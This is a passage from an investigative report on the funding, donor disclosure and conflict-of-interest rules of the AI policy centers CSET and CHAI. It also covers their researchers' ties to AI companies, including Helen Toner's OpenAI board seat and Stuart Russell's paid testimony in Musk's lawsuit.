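PhD students are somewhere in between. Founders Pledge wrote that CHAI was funding and training 25 to 30 of them in 2020–21. If CHAI had spent its entire 2020 budget on 25 students, each would have received $66,000, with nothing left for five staff members, postdocs or interns, so other sources probably covered part of the cost. Some students have outside fellowships, which make them less exposed to a decision by CHAI's main donor. CHAI's *Rachel Freedman selected as inaugural Cooperative AI Fellow* (2024) announced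 one, and Russell reported in 2022 that another student, Alyssa Li Dayan, had received one from the Hertz Foundation.

Professors' own laboratories could spread the risk in the same way, but two of them have also received money from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* records a $775,000 gift in February 2025 to Dragan's laboratory, and the funder gave the lab another $59,400 through BERI. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* lists $1,111,000 over three years for students of Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor. CHAI's 2022 report includes papers that Steinhardt co-wrote, which shows how hard it is to separate the center from a professor's own group.

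| What the count includes | Amount added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Direct grants for CHAI | $17,710,796 | $17,710,796 |
| Known grants through BERI for CHAI | $2,280,050 | $19,990,846 |
| Grants for the Dragan and Steinhardt laboratories | $1,945,400 | $21,936,246 |

The middle total is the best measure of what Coefficient Giving, the founding funder, has spent on CHAI itself. The largest total is more useful for judging how freely CHAI's professors can disagree with the funder, because a professor who offends it could lose support for a laboratory as well as for the center.

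### CHAI and CSET without their founding funder

Open Philanthropy's share of CHAI's identified funding is close to its share of CSET's lifetime funding up to 2023, but keeping CHAI running without that money would cost much less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $799,000 gift equaled nearly half of what CHAI spent in 2020. Two or three gifts of that size each year could sustain CHAI at about that scale, while CSET, with a budget of around $14 million, would need 17 or 18. CSET has many more named donors, but its entire budget comes from grants and gifts, and it might have to close if they stopped. CHAI would more likely shrink into a group of professors and students working in separate laboratories, at least two of which have also taken money from Open Philanthropy.

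## Disclosure rules: what outsiders can find out

No law requires CSET or CHAI to tell the public who funds it. CSET publishes a donor list anyway, but CHAI does not. Because CHAI is part of a public university, outsiders have a legal right to see some of its researchers' financial forms. CSET is part of Georgetown, a private university that can withhold the equivalent forms. The same donor is the largest funder of both centers, and the best public record of its funding comes from the donor itself.

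### Donor pages and annual reports

CSET's funding policy sorts donors into six bands by lifetime giving but gives no dates or purposes, so readers cannot tell which donors paid for chip research and which for biotechnology. Two donors are anonymous, one in the $15,000 to $199,999 band and the other in the $2,500 to $14,999 band. Together they have given at most about 0.2 percent of what Open Philanthropy gave, which is too little to affect the center's finances. However, outsiders cannot check whether either donor has a stake in a subject CSET studies.

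Even the names of small donors can be informative. CSET's donor list includes Richard Danzig, who has given less than $15,000 and whose report Open Philanthropy cited in its case for funding the center. Readers could not see this connection if the list omitted small donors.

The annual reports also list gifts by year, but a year's list can leave out money the center used that year. In 2025, CSET held a workshop on open science with support from the National Science Foundation, which is not on that year's donor list. CSET may have received the money earlier, or it may not count a federal grant as a gift.

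CHAI's donation page explains how to give but doesn't list past donors. *2022 Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) has a section whose title includes "funding related info", but it covers hires, visitors and workshops and names no donor to the center. Outsiders have to assemble the list from donors' own records, as EA Forum contributors did for three donors in 2022.

Few university laboratories publish donor lists, so CHAI is not unusual in lacking one. But Russell reported in 2023 that, besides publishing technical papers, the center had advised extensively on draft AI regulations in the European Union and the United States, and people who receive policy advice have good reason to ask who paid for it.

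### The funder's grant pages

Open Philanthropy's grant pages give exact sums and usually the length of the grant and the name of the employee who investigated it. They leave out the signed agreements and payment dates. When Open Philanthropy changed the amount of CHAI's renewal in April 2024, it noted the change but not the old figure. A search by recipient can also miss grants that reached CHAI through BERI, such as the one described in Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative CHAI Internships*.

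Recipients continued to review these pages after the launch grants. Berkeley staff reviewed the page on CHAI's 2021 renewal, and CSET staff reviewed the page on the $8 million grant of the same year. These reviews probably make the pages more accurate, since a center knows its own staff, plans and budget. They are especially useful for those two grants because the investigator reviewed each page but did not write it.

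This makes the text less candid, because a center has an obvious reason to want its funder's doubts removed. Readers see only the final text, so they cannot tell what changes anyone requested.

Open Philanthropy's pages on CHAI suggest that a recipient's review does not always remove frank statements. Berkeley staff reviewed *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, which still gave the center only an even chance of meeting its two-year target. The page on the 2021 renewal, which was more than twice as large, has one sentence on the grant's purpose and no assessment of CHAI's first five years. Since Berkeley staff reviewed both pages, their review alone cannot explain the difference. Open Philanthropy had stopped publishing its forecasts by 2019, so a general decision to write less is a likelier cause.

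### Why neither center files its own tax return

Most American charities report their finances to the Internal Revenue Service each year on Form 990, which anyone can read. Each return covers a whole legal organization, and both centers are parts of universities. Georgetown's return combines CSET's income and spending with the rest of the university's. The University of California, as a state institution, does not have to file a Form 990. The UC Berkeley Foundation, a separate charity that accepts checks for CHAI, does file one, but its return covers gifts to the entire campus.

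If CSET were a freestanding nonprofit, outsiders could see its yearly revenue, spending and reserves, the pay of its senior staff, and certain dealings with insiders. They could then tell whether it had saved enough to operate for long after 2025 without its founding funder.

The charity's tax return would probably not name donors, because most charities can remove the names from the public copy. It could still reveal heavy dependence on a few of them. To show that they have broad public support, many charities must report how far large private donors' gifts exceed 2 percent of total support over five years. Suppose a charity raises $100 million in that time, $90 million of it from one foundation and the rest from donors who each gave less than $2 million. Its return would show $88 million in excess gifts, so a reader would know that one donor, or very few, had given nearly all the money.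 A charity this dependent might also fail the public support test, become a private foundation under tax law, and have to publish its donors' names.

BERI, which hired engineers for CHAI, is a separate charity that files its own tax return, so outsiders can learn more about BERI's finances than about CHAI's.

Jewish Insider's *Foreign funding of U.S. nonprofits takes center stage at House hearing* (2026) reported that Republicans on the House Ways and Means Committee had urged Democrats to help them expand Form 990 to include donations from foreign sources. Readers would learn little about either center from the change, since neither files the form and their founding funder is American.

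### CSET's conflict-of-interest rules

CSET staff must follow both Georgetown's rules and the center's own. According to Georgetown University's *Financial Conflict of Interest*, all faculty and most staff file disclosure forms every year. Investigators, roughly those who work on research with outside sponsors, must also update their forms within 30 days of discovering or acquiring a relevant financial interest. Under Georgetown University's *Compliance with University Financial Conflict of Interest*, staff must report significant interests that reasonably relate to their university duties, including those of family members. For investigators, the threshold for income from an outside source is $5,000 over two years. Employees who do not file annually must still disclose when a situation calls for it, according to Georgetown University's *Financial Conflicts of Interest Policy*.

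CSET's own policy is broader. Employees must tell their managers about any "external obligations, relationships, or material interests" that may overlap with their work, with no minimum dollar amount. These could include an unpaid advisory role or a close friendship with someone at a company under study. CSET keeps the disclosures in an internal register and reviews them whenever a new project begins and "biannually," which usually means twice a year but can mean every two years.

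When CSET finds a real or apparent conflict, it can add a disclosure to the report, recuse the employee from the project, or take some other measure. The employee's project lead and the center's director of people and operations decide which measure to take.

The review at the start of a project is the most valuable part of these rules, because recusal works best before someone has influenced the findings. The weakest part may be who decides, because a project lead who needs the conflicted person's expertise to meet a deadline has a reason to prefer a line of disclosure to a recusal. The operations director has less at stake in any one project, but the policy does not specify who decides when the executive director has the conflict.

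The register is not public, and CSET does not publish the number of recusals. Outsiders can therefore read the rules but cannot judge how strictly the center applies them.

Both sets of rules also concern the interests of individuals. Open Philanthropy's grants went to Georgetown, so they don't count as an analyst's outside income, even if they pay the analyst's whole salary. If that analyst wrote about AI regulation, a subject on which the funder has published opinions, there would be no personal tie to enter in the register. CSET relies on its donor list to disclose that kind of dependence.

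### Berkeley's conflict-of-interest rules

CHAI does not appear to have published its own conflict-of-interest rules, so its researchers follow the university's, which vary by funding source. The University of California's *Conflict of interest* lists separate policies for private sponsors and for federal agencies such as the National Science Foundation. Most of CHAI's known funding is private.

The University of California's policy on private sponsors, *Disclosure of Financial Interests and Management of Conflicts of Interest* (2018), relies on a state form called the 700-U. The policy covers grants and contracts, as well as gifts that a donor designates for a particular project, a principal investigator (the scientist responsible for the research), or a research program that a principal investigator heads. Gifts to CHAI probably qualify, since Russell heads the center.

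The investigator must report financial interests in the sponsor, including those of a spouse or registered domestic partner and dependent children. Reportable interests include:

- a job, consulting role or management position with the sponsor
- an investment of $2,000 or more
- income or loans totaling $500 or more
- a gift worth $50 or more, and some paid travel.

Income, gifts and travel count if they came in the 12 months before the offer of funding. The investigator files a disclosure before the university's final acceptance of the money, and again within 30 days of a renewal. A campus official or an independent committee reviews any reported interest. The committee must do the review if the investigator received at least $10,000 from the sponsor in the past year, owns a stake in it worth at least that much, or holds a management position there. The university cannot spend the money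 until it has dealt with any conflict.

Unlike CSET's register, the 700-U forms are open to public inspection. They include the funder's name and the amount of funding, even when the investigator has no interest to report. Someone who requested every form filed for CHAI since 2016 might be able to reconstruct much of the donor list that the center does not publish. Section 92956 of the California Education Code protects donors' identities in records that a UC campus foundation maintains, but the 700-U forms are the university's own records and seem to fall outside that protection.

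The University of California requires no form for support from the private organizations on its *List of “Exempt Organizations”*. If Good Ventures is on the list, forms may not exist for CHAI's largest grants, so anyone planning a request should check it first. The policy also leaves a gap by applying to the "sponsor or donor" without mentioning a separate organization that recommends the gift. A researcher with consulting income from Open Philanthropy might conclude that they need not report it on a form about money from Good Ventures.

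The most serious gap is that the form covers only interests in the sponsor. A professor who owned shares in an AI company and used a foundation's grant to study that company's models would not have to report the shares on the form. Other university rules might still apply. The University of California's *Compendium of Conflict of Interest and Related Policies* lists several, including one for staff.

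Outsiders have obtained Berkeley disclosures before. ProPublica's *Dollars for Profs* (2019) included 397 of them in a database of records from universities and the National Institutes of Health. One, from 2018, names the CHAI researcher Andrew Critch and BERI. The entry lists no amount and does not describe their relationship, so a reader would need the original form to understand it.

### Funding statements in papers

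A statement in a paper can show who paid for that work, which a donor list cannot. When a CSET report has no conflict statement, its authors may have had no conflict, or the center may have handled a conflict in some other way. Most of Open Philanthropy's money for CSET was general support, so many reports would have no single sponsor to name.

How much CHAI's papers disclose about funding depends partly on where they are published. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has required authors to disclose funding and competing interests since 2020, while some other venues leave more to authors' discretion. CHAI's papers also often have authors from several institutions. Eleven people wrote its paper on defeating superhuman Go programs, and a list of their funders would not show who paid for which part.

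Checking twenty recent publications from each center would give a fair idea of whether its researchers routinely name their funders. Checking every paper would be slow, since CHAI researchers published 54 in the 18 months to the end of 2021. The check should count funding statements and conflict-of-interest statements separately, because a paper can acknowledge funding from Open Philanthropy and still omit an author's job at an AI company.

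### What the House requires of witnesses

The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) describes the House's Truth-in-Testimony rule for witnesses from outside government. They must disclose any federal grants, federal contracts or foreign government payments related to the hearing's subject that they or the organization they represent received in the past 36 months. They must also disclose whether they serve as a director, officer, adviser or other fiduciary for an organization with an interest in that subject. The House publishes these disclosures no later than a day after the testimony.

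The House rule does not cover private American donors, so when Toner testified to a House Judiciary subcommittee about trade secrets and AI in 2025, she could have complied fully without mentioning Open Philanthropy or Google.org. The rule also covers only current roles, so a witness who had left a company's board would not have to list that role. It does not apply to Senate testimony, which CSET's William Hannas gave the same year.

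Even for foreign money, much depends on what a witness considers relevant. *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, by the government watchdog group POGO, examined 21 appearances before the House Foreign Affairs Committee by experts from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Witnesses reported relevant foreign funding in six cases and none in 14, and one form was missing. All 14 of those answers may have been correct. But CSIS publishes its donors, so readers can compare them with a witness's form, as Responsible Statecraft (2021) pointed out. Readers could make the same comparison for CSET but not for CHAI.

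The rule does not cover private meetings with lawmakers. In early 2023, Russell met Representative Bill Foster and staff of three senators, including Majority Leader Chuck Schumer.

### How the centers compare with transparency standards

The Quincy Institute, which argues for a more restrained US foreign policy, rates think tanks on a five-star scale in its Think Tank Funding Tracker. CSET is not among the think tanks named in the tracker's published method, but the method's questions are simple enough to apply to both centers.

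| Question | CSET | CHAI |
|---|---|---|
| Does it update its donor list every year? | Yes | No |
| Does it publish a donor list? | Yes | No |
| Is the list free of anonymous donors of $10,000 or more? | No | No list |
| Does it give exact sums? (two stars) | No | No |
| If not, does it use at least four bands? | Yes | No |
| Stars | 3 | 0 |

CSET would earn a fourth star by naming its larger anonymous donor, and a fifth by also publishing exact sums. A rater using only the 2025 annual report would already give it four stars, because the report's donor list has four funding bands and no anonymous donors.

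These stars measure how a center presents its donors, not how much it depends on them. The tracker collects figures only on money from foreign governments, the US government and Pentagon contractors. It would record CSET's small gifts from Leidos, but has no category for the more than $100 million from Open Philanthropy.

A second standard, from the transparency group Transparify, requires more disclosure about how a center uses its money. According to Transparify's *How We Rate Think Tanks’ Financial Transparency*, a five-star think tank makes clear who its donors are, how much each gave and what the money paid for. CSET names nearly all its donors and gives approximate amounts, but does not match gifts to projects. CHAI would probably get zero stars, the rating for think tanks with no up-to-date information on their funding. Transparify does not judge the sources of funding and objects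 only to hiding them.

Many American think tanks disclose less than CSET. Responsible Statecraft's *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks*, based on the tracker's 2024 figures, found that 30 of 75 leading foreign policy think tanks disclose nothing about their funding. It also cited a survey by the research network On Think Tanks in which 35 percent of North American think tanks disclosed their funding sources, compared with 67 percent in Asia and 58 percent in Africa.

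### Should the centers publish exact sums and a conflict register?

If CSET published the exact sum each donor gave, readers could calculate each funder's share of its funding, which has been impossible since 2024 because CSET's donation bands are now too wide. This would take little extra work, because CSET already uses the sums to put donors in bands and has only about 30 donors to list.

Donor privacy is the more serious objection. Donors may not want requests from other charities, public criticism or speculation about their wealth, and some might stop giving. Such concerns led California's legislature to protect donors to UC campus foundations by law. The argument is strong for someone who gives $5,000, but weak for Google.org, and weaker still for the Hewlett Foundation and Good Ventures, whose grants are already public. Both centers could publish exact sums for organizations and for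 anyone who provides more than, say, 5 percent of a center's annual income, and use bands for everyone else.

A public conflict register would let someone reading about export controls see whether the author owned shares in a chipmaker. Berkeley's forms show that this kind of public disclosure is workable. But CSET's register covers personal relationships as well as money, and staff might report less if they knew strangers would read it. Someone would also have to decide what to withhold and keep dozens of entries current. Some readers would dismiss sound research because of a trivial tie.

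CSET could avoid most of these problems by stating relevant ties in each report and publishing how many conflicts and recusals it records each year. If it reported dozens of conflicts and no recusals, readers would have reason to ask how it had handled the conflicts.

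## Employment and board records: center researchers with ties to AI companies

An AI company can form close ties with a research center that don't appear in donor lists. It can appoint one of the center's staff to its board, hire a professor, or bring in researchers to co-write a report. The best-known case is Helen Toner, who now runs CSET. She sat on OpenAI's board for two years, and the company's chief executive rebuked her over a paper she had co-written for the center. CHAI's closest ties are through its professors, some of whom took jobs in the industry.

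### From Open Philanthropy to OpenAI's board

Toner's career connects the funder, the center and the company. At Open Philanthropy, she advised grantmakers and policymakers on AI, according to CSET's biography of her. She then lived in Beijing and studied China's AI industry as an affiliate of an Oxford research center. She has helped shape CSET's strategy since it opened in 2019, and Joel Hellman, the dean of its parent school at Georgetown, credits her with building it "from the ground up". She also led a multimillion-dollar program of CSET grants to technical researchers, so she has worked both as a grantmaker and as a researcher.

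OpenAI (2021) announced Helen Toner's appointment to its board in September 2021, citing her post at CSET and her expertise in AI policy. The board ran the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's business, and it could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Open Philanthropy had once held a seat on the board. Toner stayed at CSET and for the next two years helped govern one of the companies the center studied.

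### The October 2023 paper

The paper *Decoding Intentions* is about costly signals, which are statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if they later back down. A government that privately assures an ally it will test its military AI has risked very little. If it makes the promise in public, or builds a testing center first, it has more to lose by breaking its word. CSET's summary lists four ways to make a signal costly and applies them in three case studies, two about governments and one about companies releasing large language models.

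The paper's case study of companies caused the trouble. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the paper criticized the hype around ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" on safety that it may have started. The paper praised OpenAI's competitor Anthropic for initially holding back its chatbot Claude. In the paper's terms, the delay was a costly signal because Anthropic gave up an early lead that it could not recover.

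Dewey Murdick, then CSET's director, told Axios (2023) that the authors had looked mainly at governments. He said that some signals in the corporate examples had gone well and others left the authors unsure.

CSET's summary does not mention Toner's board seat or name OpenAI or Anthropic. This omission proves little, because authors normally disclose such ties beside their biographies or in a note. OpenAI had publicly announced the seat two years earlier, but a policymaker reading about language models might not have known that. The disclosure would have been most useful in the case study, next to the comparison of the two companies.

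### Altman's objection and Toner's departure

Altman met Toner to discuss the paper and reprimanded her in an email that the New York Times later saw. He told her that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach, according to Futurism's account of the Times report. He also tried to remove her from the board, according to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*, which cited the Times.

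Another director, Tasha McCauley, later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reported that she said Altman had misled a fellow director by claiming that McCauley wanted Toner gone. Altman defended his character at the same trial, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*.

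Like Altman, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, disliked the paper. He said in a deposition that he had found it a strange thing for a board member to publish, and close to inappropriate. He still joined fellow directors Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo in removing Altman in November 2023.

The directors have given much broader reasons for the firing than the paper, although the timing suggests that the paper led to it. According to the Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that Altman resisted oversight and lied, and that senior leaders at the company were concerned. Toner testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal. After she stepped down, she wrote in a post quoted by Robison (2023) that the directors had not been trying to slow OpenAI's work. The quarrel over the paper was probably one dispute in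 a larger breakdown of trust.

Altman returned within five days. Staff had threatened to leave en masse, according to Fortune (2024), and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who removed him to keep his seat.

Toner kept her job at CSET, which made her interim executive director on September 2, 2025. CSET still called her interim when she testified to the Senate in April 2026, but her current biography omits the word. The biography lists her job at Open Philanthropy but not her former seat on OpenAI's board. The seat is too well known for CSET to be hiding it. Still, Toner often comments in the press on AI companies, including on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and readers who check her credentials on CSET's website should be able to learn that she once helped govern OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

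### Judging a company and answering to it

Toner was judging a company that she helped govern. The usual worry is that a director in this position will be too kind, because she shares responsibility for the company's decisions. Toner and her co-authors were critical of OpenAI, but a director may also judge a company too harshly if she has lost patience with its chief executive. Any director may also leave out something important because she learned it in confidence. Readers could not have checked for either problem. CSET's current policy allows for recusal, and Toner could have removed most of the conflict by leaving the corporate case study to her co-authors.

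Altman's pressure on Toner, an OpenAI director, over her research was a separate conflict. OpenAI does not appear among CSET's corporate donors, so he had no donation to withdraw. His leverage was her seat on OpenAI's board, which he could try to take away.

He had a reasonable case. Directors owe loyalty to the organization they govern, and a regulator could quote a director's published criticism against it. Most boards expect members to raise complaints privately. But OpenAI's board governed a nonprofit. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the jury that nonprofit directors must be faithful to the mission, which in OpenAI's case included safety. A director who studies AI policy for a living could argue that publishing an honest comparison of the companies served that mission. Even so, she could have warned her fellow directors before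 publication.

CSET still publishes the paper despite the pressure. It later put Toner in charge, which is good evidence that the center did not punish her for offending a frontier lab. The dispute could still affect what other researchers write. An academic who has followed it and wants to keep a board seat has a reason to cut criticism of the company from a paper. Readers who suspect this will discount the academic's praise for the company.

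Disclosing an author's seat on a company's board helps readers weigh a paper, but it doesn't protect the author from the company's influence. A center could protect its staff better by having the company agree in writing, before any of them joins the company's board, not to use the seat to influence their research.

### CHAI's professors and their company jobs

Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's professors, took leave from Berkeley to lead AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Pieter Abbeel was a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017. He co-founded the robotics company Covariant and joined Amazon in 2024 when it hired Covariant's founders. Amazon builds its own AI models and is a large investor in Anthropic.

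In September 2026, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* included some of its researchers' company ties and omitted the most important ones.

| Person | Role at CHAI | Company tie | On the people page? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anca Dragan | Professor | Leading AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind | No |
| Pieter Abbeel | Professor | OpenAI, 2016–2017 | Yes |
| Pieter Abbeel | Professor | Covariant and Amazon | No |
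| Serina Chang | Professor | Postdoctoral work at Microsoft Research | Yes |
| Andrew Critch | Part-time research scientist | Chief executive of Encultured AI | Yes |
| Mark Nitzberg | Executive director | Formerly at Amazon | Yes |

The omission is more likely due to neglect than concealment. The page still describes the psychologist Tania Lombrozo as about to join Princeton in July 2018. Dragan's page at CITRIS, a University of California research institute, also describes her laboratory without mentioning Google. Even so, outsiders can't tell from either page whom she works for or whether her leave has ended.

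CHAI mostly publishes technical papers rather than assessments of companies, so a professor's job at Google DeepMind affects fewer of its conclusions than a similar job held by a CSET researcher would affect CSET's. The job matters more when CHAI's students look for weaknesses in Google's models or when the center advises governments on AI regulation. A student whose adviser leads a safety team at the company might soften criticism of it without being asked.

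Berkeley's disclosure forms are unlikely to reveal a researcher's tie to an AI company. Dragan had already started at Google DeepMind when Open Philanthropy made its 2025 gift to her laboratory, but her Google salary would not belong on a form about another organization's gift.

A professor on full-time leave works for the company, so nobody should mistake her for an independent judge of it, as they might if she held both jobs at once. This advantage depends on the center telling people that she is on leave.

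The page discloses a tie to one of CHAI's donors more openly. According to his entry, Critch supports both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and BERI. Donor records would show the fund's gift but not his connection to the fund.

Of the 22 former CHAI students and staff on the page, three work at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI, one at Google and one at Meta, though some entries may be out of date. None is listed as working at Anthropic. Five have university posts, and another five went to AI safety nonprofits such as METR and FAR AI.

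These careers give students a reason to stay on good terms with frontier labs, and more diverse donors would not change that. A student on a fellowship from a neutral foundation might still hope to work at OpenAI after graduating.

### Stuart Russell's paid testimony

On May 4, 2026, Russell testified for Musk in the lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Musk accused them of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission in order to enrich insiders. Musk also ran xAI, a direct competitor of OpenAI. Russell was Musk's only expert witness on AI technology, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026).

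Accounts of Stuart Russell's fee for testifying for Elon Musk differ. *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner, puts it at $5,000 an hour. The CSR Journal's *Stuart Russell Testifies for Elon Musk at $5,000/Hour, Highlights AI Risks* gives the same rate for up to 40 hours of preparation, and $1,500 an hour after that. It says Russell expected about $235,000 in total, a fifth of his income for the year, and that the money came through Musk's family office. A live blog by The Verge, reposted by AIChief as *We now have a very boring expert witness testifying to AI risks*, gives $4,000 an hour for the first 40 hours and $1,500 after that.

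The $235,000 total is consistent with either hourly rate for the first 40 hours. At $5,000 an hour, those hours cost $200,000, which leaves $35,000 for about 23 more hours. At $4,000, they cost $160,000, which leaves $75,000 for exactly 50 more. The $5,000 figure has slightly better support because the Associated Press and a second outlet both give it, though the second may have copied the first. A trial transcript would be better evidence. So would the written report that federal rules normally require from a paid expert, which must state the fee.

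The discrepancy makes little difference to the conflict. In either version, Russell earned far more per hour than Schizer, who charged $1,500. But Russell probably earned less overall, since Schizer estimated that he had received $300,000 to $375,000 so far.

Russell told the court about a tension between safety and the pursuit of AGI, or human-level AI. He expected whichever company developed it first to gain a growing lead over everyone else. He also described discrimination, job losses and chatbot users developing psychosis. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had ruled out any discussion of extinction, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). Russell was not asked to review OpenAI's corporate documents in detail or assess its internal safety policies. The jury found in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*,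 so the verdict does not show how jurors viewed Russell's evidence.

The fee almost certainly did not create Russell's opinions. He founded CHAI ten years before the trial because he was concerned about advanced AI, and in March 2023 he and Musk both signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced systems. Musk's lawyers had every reason to know what Russell thought before they hired him, so this is a selection effect, with a litigant choosing an expert instead of a donor choosing whom to fund. Parties in American lawsuits routinely pay their experts, and the fee, which was public within a day or so, was better disclosed than the professors' jobs are on CHAI's people page.

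Payment can still affect what an expert emphasizes. Russell's warning about a race applies to xAI as much as to OpenAI, and the judge remarked on the irony of Musk building a company in the same field. But Musk's lawyers chose what to ask him, and Musk was suing only OpenAI's side.

The best test of whether the fee has done visible harm is whether Russell is as critical of Musk's xAI from now on as he is of OpenAI and Google. If he criticizes the other companies but says little about xAI, readers would have grounds for suspicion, though he might have other reasons for holding back.

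The testimony also has a downside for CHAI, though there is no record that the center received any of the money. OpenAI may be less willing to cooperate with a center whose founder testified for its opponent. By testifying, he also made it easier for OpenAI's defenders to dismiss his next warning as the opinion of a Musk witness, which would be unfair because he has held these views for years.

### Writing reports with company staff

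CSET researchers have also worked directly with frontier labs. Konaev and Lohn helped write *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a workshop report that OpenAI led with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, which is separate from CHAI. Anthropic and Microsoft were also involved. The report identifies six steps AI labs could take to reduce hostility, prevent conflicts from escalating and improve trust.

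Konaev and Lohn's paper with OpenAI came out in August 2023, while Toner was on OpenAI's board. The collaboration did not stop CSET from criticizing OpenAI two months later in *Decoding Intentions*. This is limited evidence of the center's independence, because Konaev and Lohn did not write the critical paper.

Toner's publications that year included a report on managing the risks of frontier AI, which grew out of a discussion that CSET held with Google DeepMind. In January 2026, CSET released another workshop report, on how AI companies use their own systems to speed up research and development.

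That last subject is hard to study without the companies' help. They know how much of their research AI already does, which experiments failed, and what they expect next year's models to do. An analyst who relied only on public announcements would learn only what the companies wanted to reveal, probably months late. Talking to company staff also helps researchers avoid recommending rules that nobody could follow.

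Companies can gain influence and credibility in return for this access, even if they ask for no money. A company decides which employees to send and what they may discuss, and it can decline the next invitation. If its staff are co-authors, they will be reluctant to approve a sentence that embarrasses their employer, so criticism may be cut before anyone outside sees a draft. The company gains credibility because readers are more likely to trust six proposals from OpenAI when researchers from Georgetown have also signed them.

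A center can limit these drawbacks by listing the participants and stating whether any company reviewed the text. It can also limit them by publishing other work on the same company without that company's involvement, as CSET did in October 2023.

### Does scarce expertise justify two roles?

Defenders of these arrangements usually argue that few people understand advanced AI well, and that companies are safer with some of those people inside. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who works at neither center, joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, but he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce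 it if the company responded well. He would help by serving on the board's safety committee.

Christiano rightly added that joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by behavior it can verify from outside. This means outsiders still need independent critics, however good the directors are, and an expert who takes a board seat becomes less able to be one.

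Toner's experience only partly supports the claim that board seats allow oversight. The directors had the power to fire the chief executive and used it. But they depended on him for information, and McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure could work only if its leaders kept the board informed. The staff's threat to leave reversed the firing within days. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the replacement directors lacked the same kind of safety experience. The company broke up her team a year later. A safety expert on a board can do much more if the directors have their own sources of information and enough employees would accept their decision.

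The public eventually learned a good deal from Toner's time on the board through her interviews and testimony. CSET's research seems to have gained much less. Murdick told Axios that he knew nothing about what had happened in OpenAI's governance. If so, Toner kept the company's confidences, as a director should, and the center gained little from her inside knowledge but was still harmed by the conflict.

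A shortage of experts is a good reason for a company to hire one, but a weaker reason to let that expert judge the company at the same time. Dragan can probably do more for the safety of Google's models from inside Google DeepMind than from Berkeley. *Decoding Intentions* could have assessed OpenAI without a sitting OpenAI director as an author, since CSET had plenty of other staff and the paper already had other authors. Russell testified about the AI race in general. Many researchers could have explained it, but few have his reputation, which was probably much of what Musk was paying for.

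Expertise is also less scarce than when CHAI opened in 2016, partly because CHAI has trained so many people. One of its former students, Lawrence Chan, evaluates language models at METR, and others lead their own nonprofits. A center that wants a frank opinion of OpenAI can ask someone like them who isn't on the company's board.

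## Board and investment records: the funder's own ties to AI companies

A researcher with no shares, board seat or friends in the AI industry can still have a conflict of interest if the donor who funds her work has one. If a center's main donor owns part of an AI company, a report that damages the company also costs the donor money, and the researcher knows it. CSET's internal register of staff conflicts would not show such a conflict.

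Open Philanthropy had ties to two frontier labs. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board, another employee sat on Anthropic's, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic. Public records confirm both board seats but show much less about the investment.

### The OpenAI grant of 2017

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) explained why it had recommended $30 million over three years in general support for OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab. Good Ventures recorded the same sum. As part of the arrangement, Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its safety and governance work. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied by proposing this partnership.

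Open Philanthropy expected to gain more from its partnership with OpenAI than from the research its grant would fund. It thought the few organizations leading AI research would be essential to making AI safe, and it wanted to be close to one of them. The grant averaged $10 million a year, about nine times the yearly average of CHAI's launch grant. Open Philanthropy was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's funding because the lab had other significant sources of revenue. It admitted that this was less true of other groups it funded in the field, which by then included CHAI.

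Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Dario and Daniela Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, where he is chief executive and she is president.

In 2016, Open Philanthropy set a two-year target for CHAI that included a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. By March 2017, at least two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. The funder presumably consulted them because they knew the subject well, but the academic center's standing with its main donor may have depended partly on employees of an AI lab.

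Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021 and that Anthropic had since hired him. He is married to Daniela Amodei and has said publicly that she owned shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. The online encyclopedia entry *Coefficient Giving* lists him on the funder's board alongside Moskovitz and Tuna. The entry may be out of date, so the organization's own list of directors would be better evidence. If he still has the seat, an Anthropic employee helps govern the organization that will decide whether to renew CHAI's and CSET's grants.

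### Muehlhauser's seat at Anthropic

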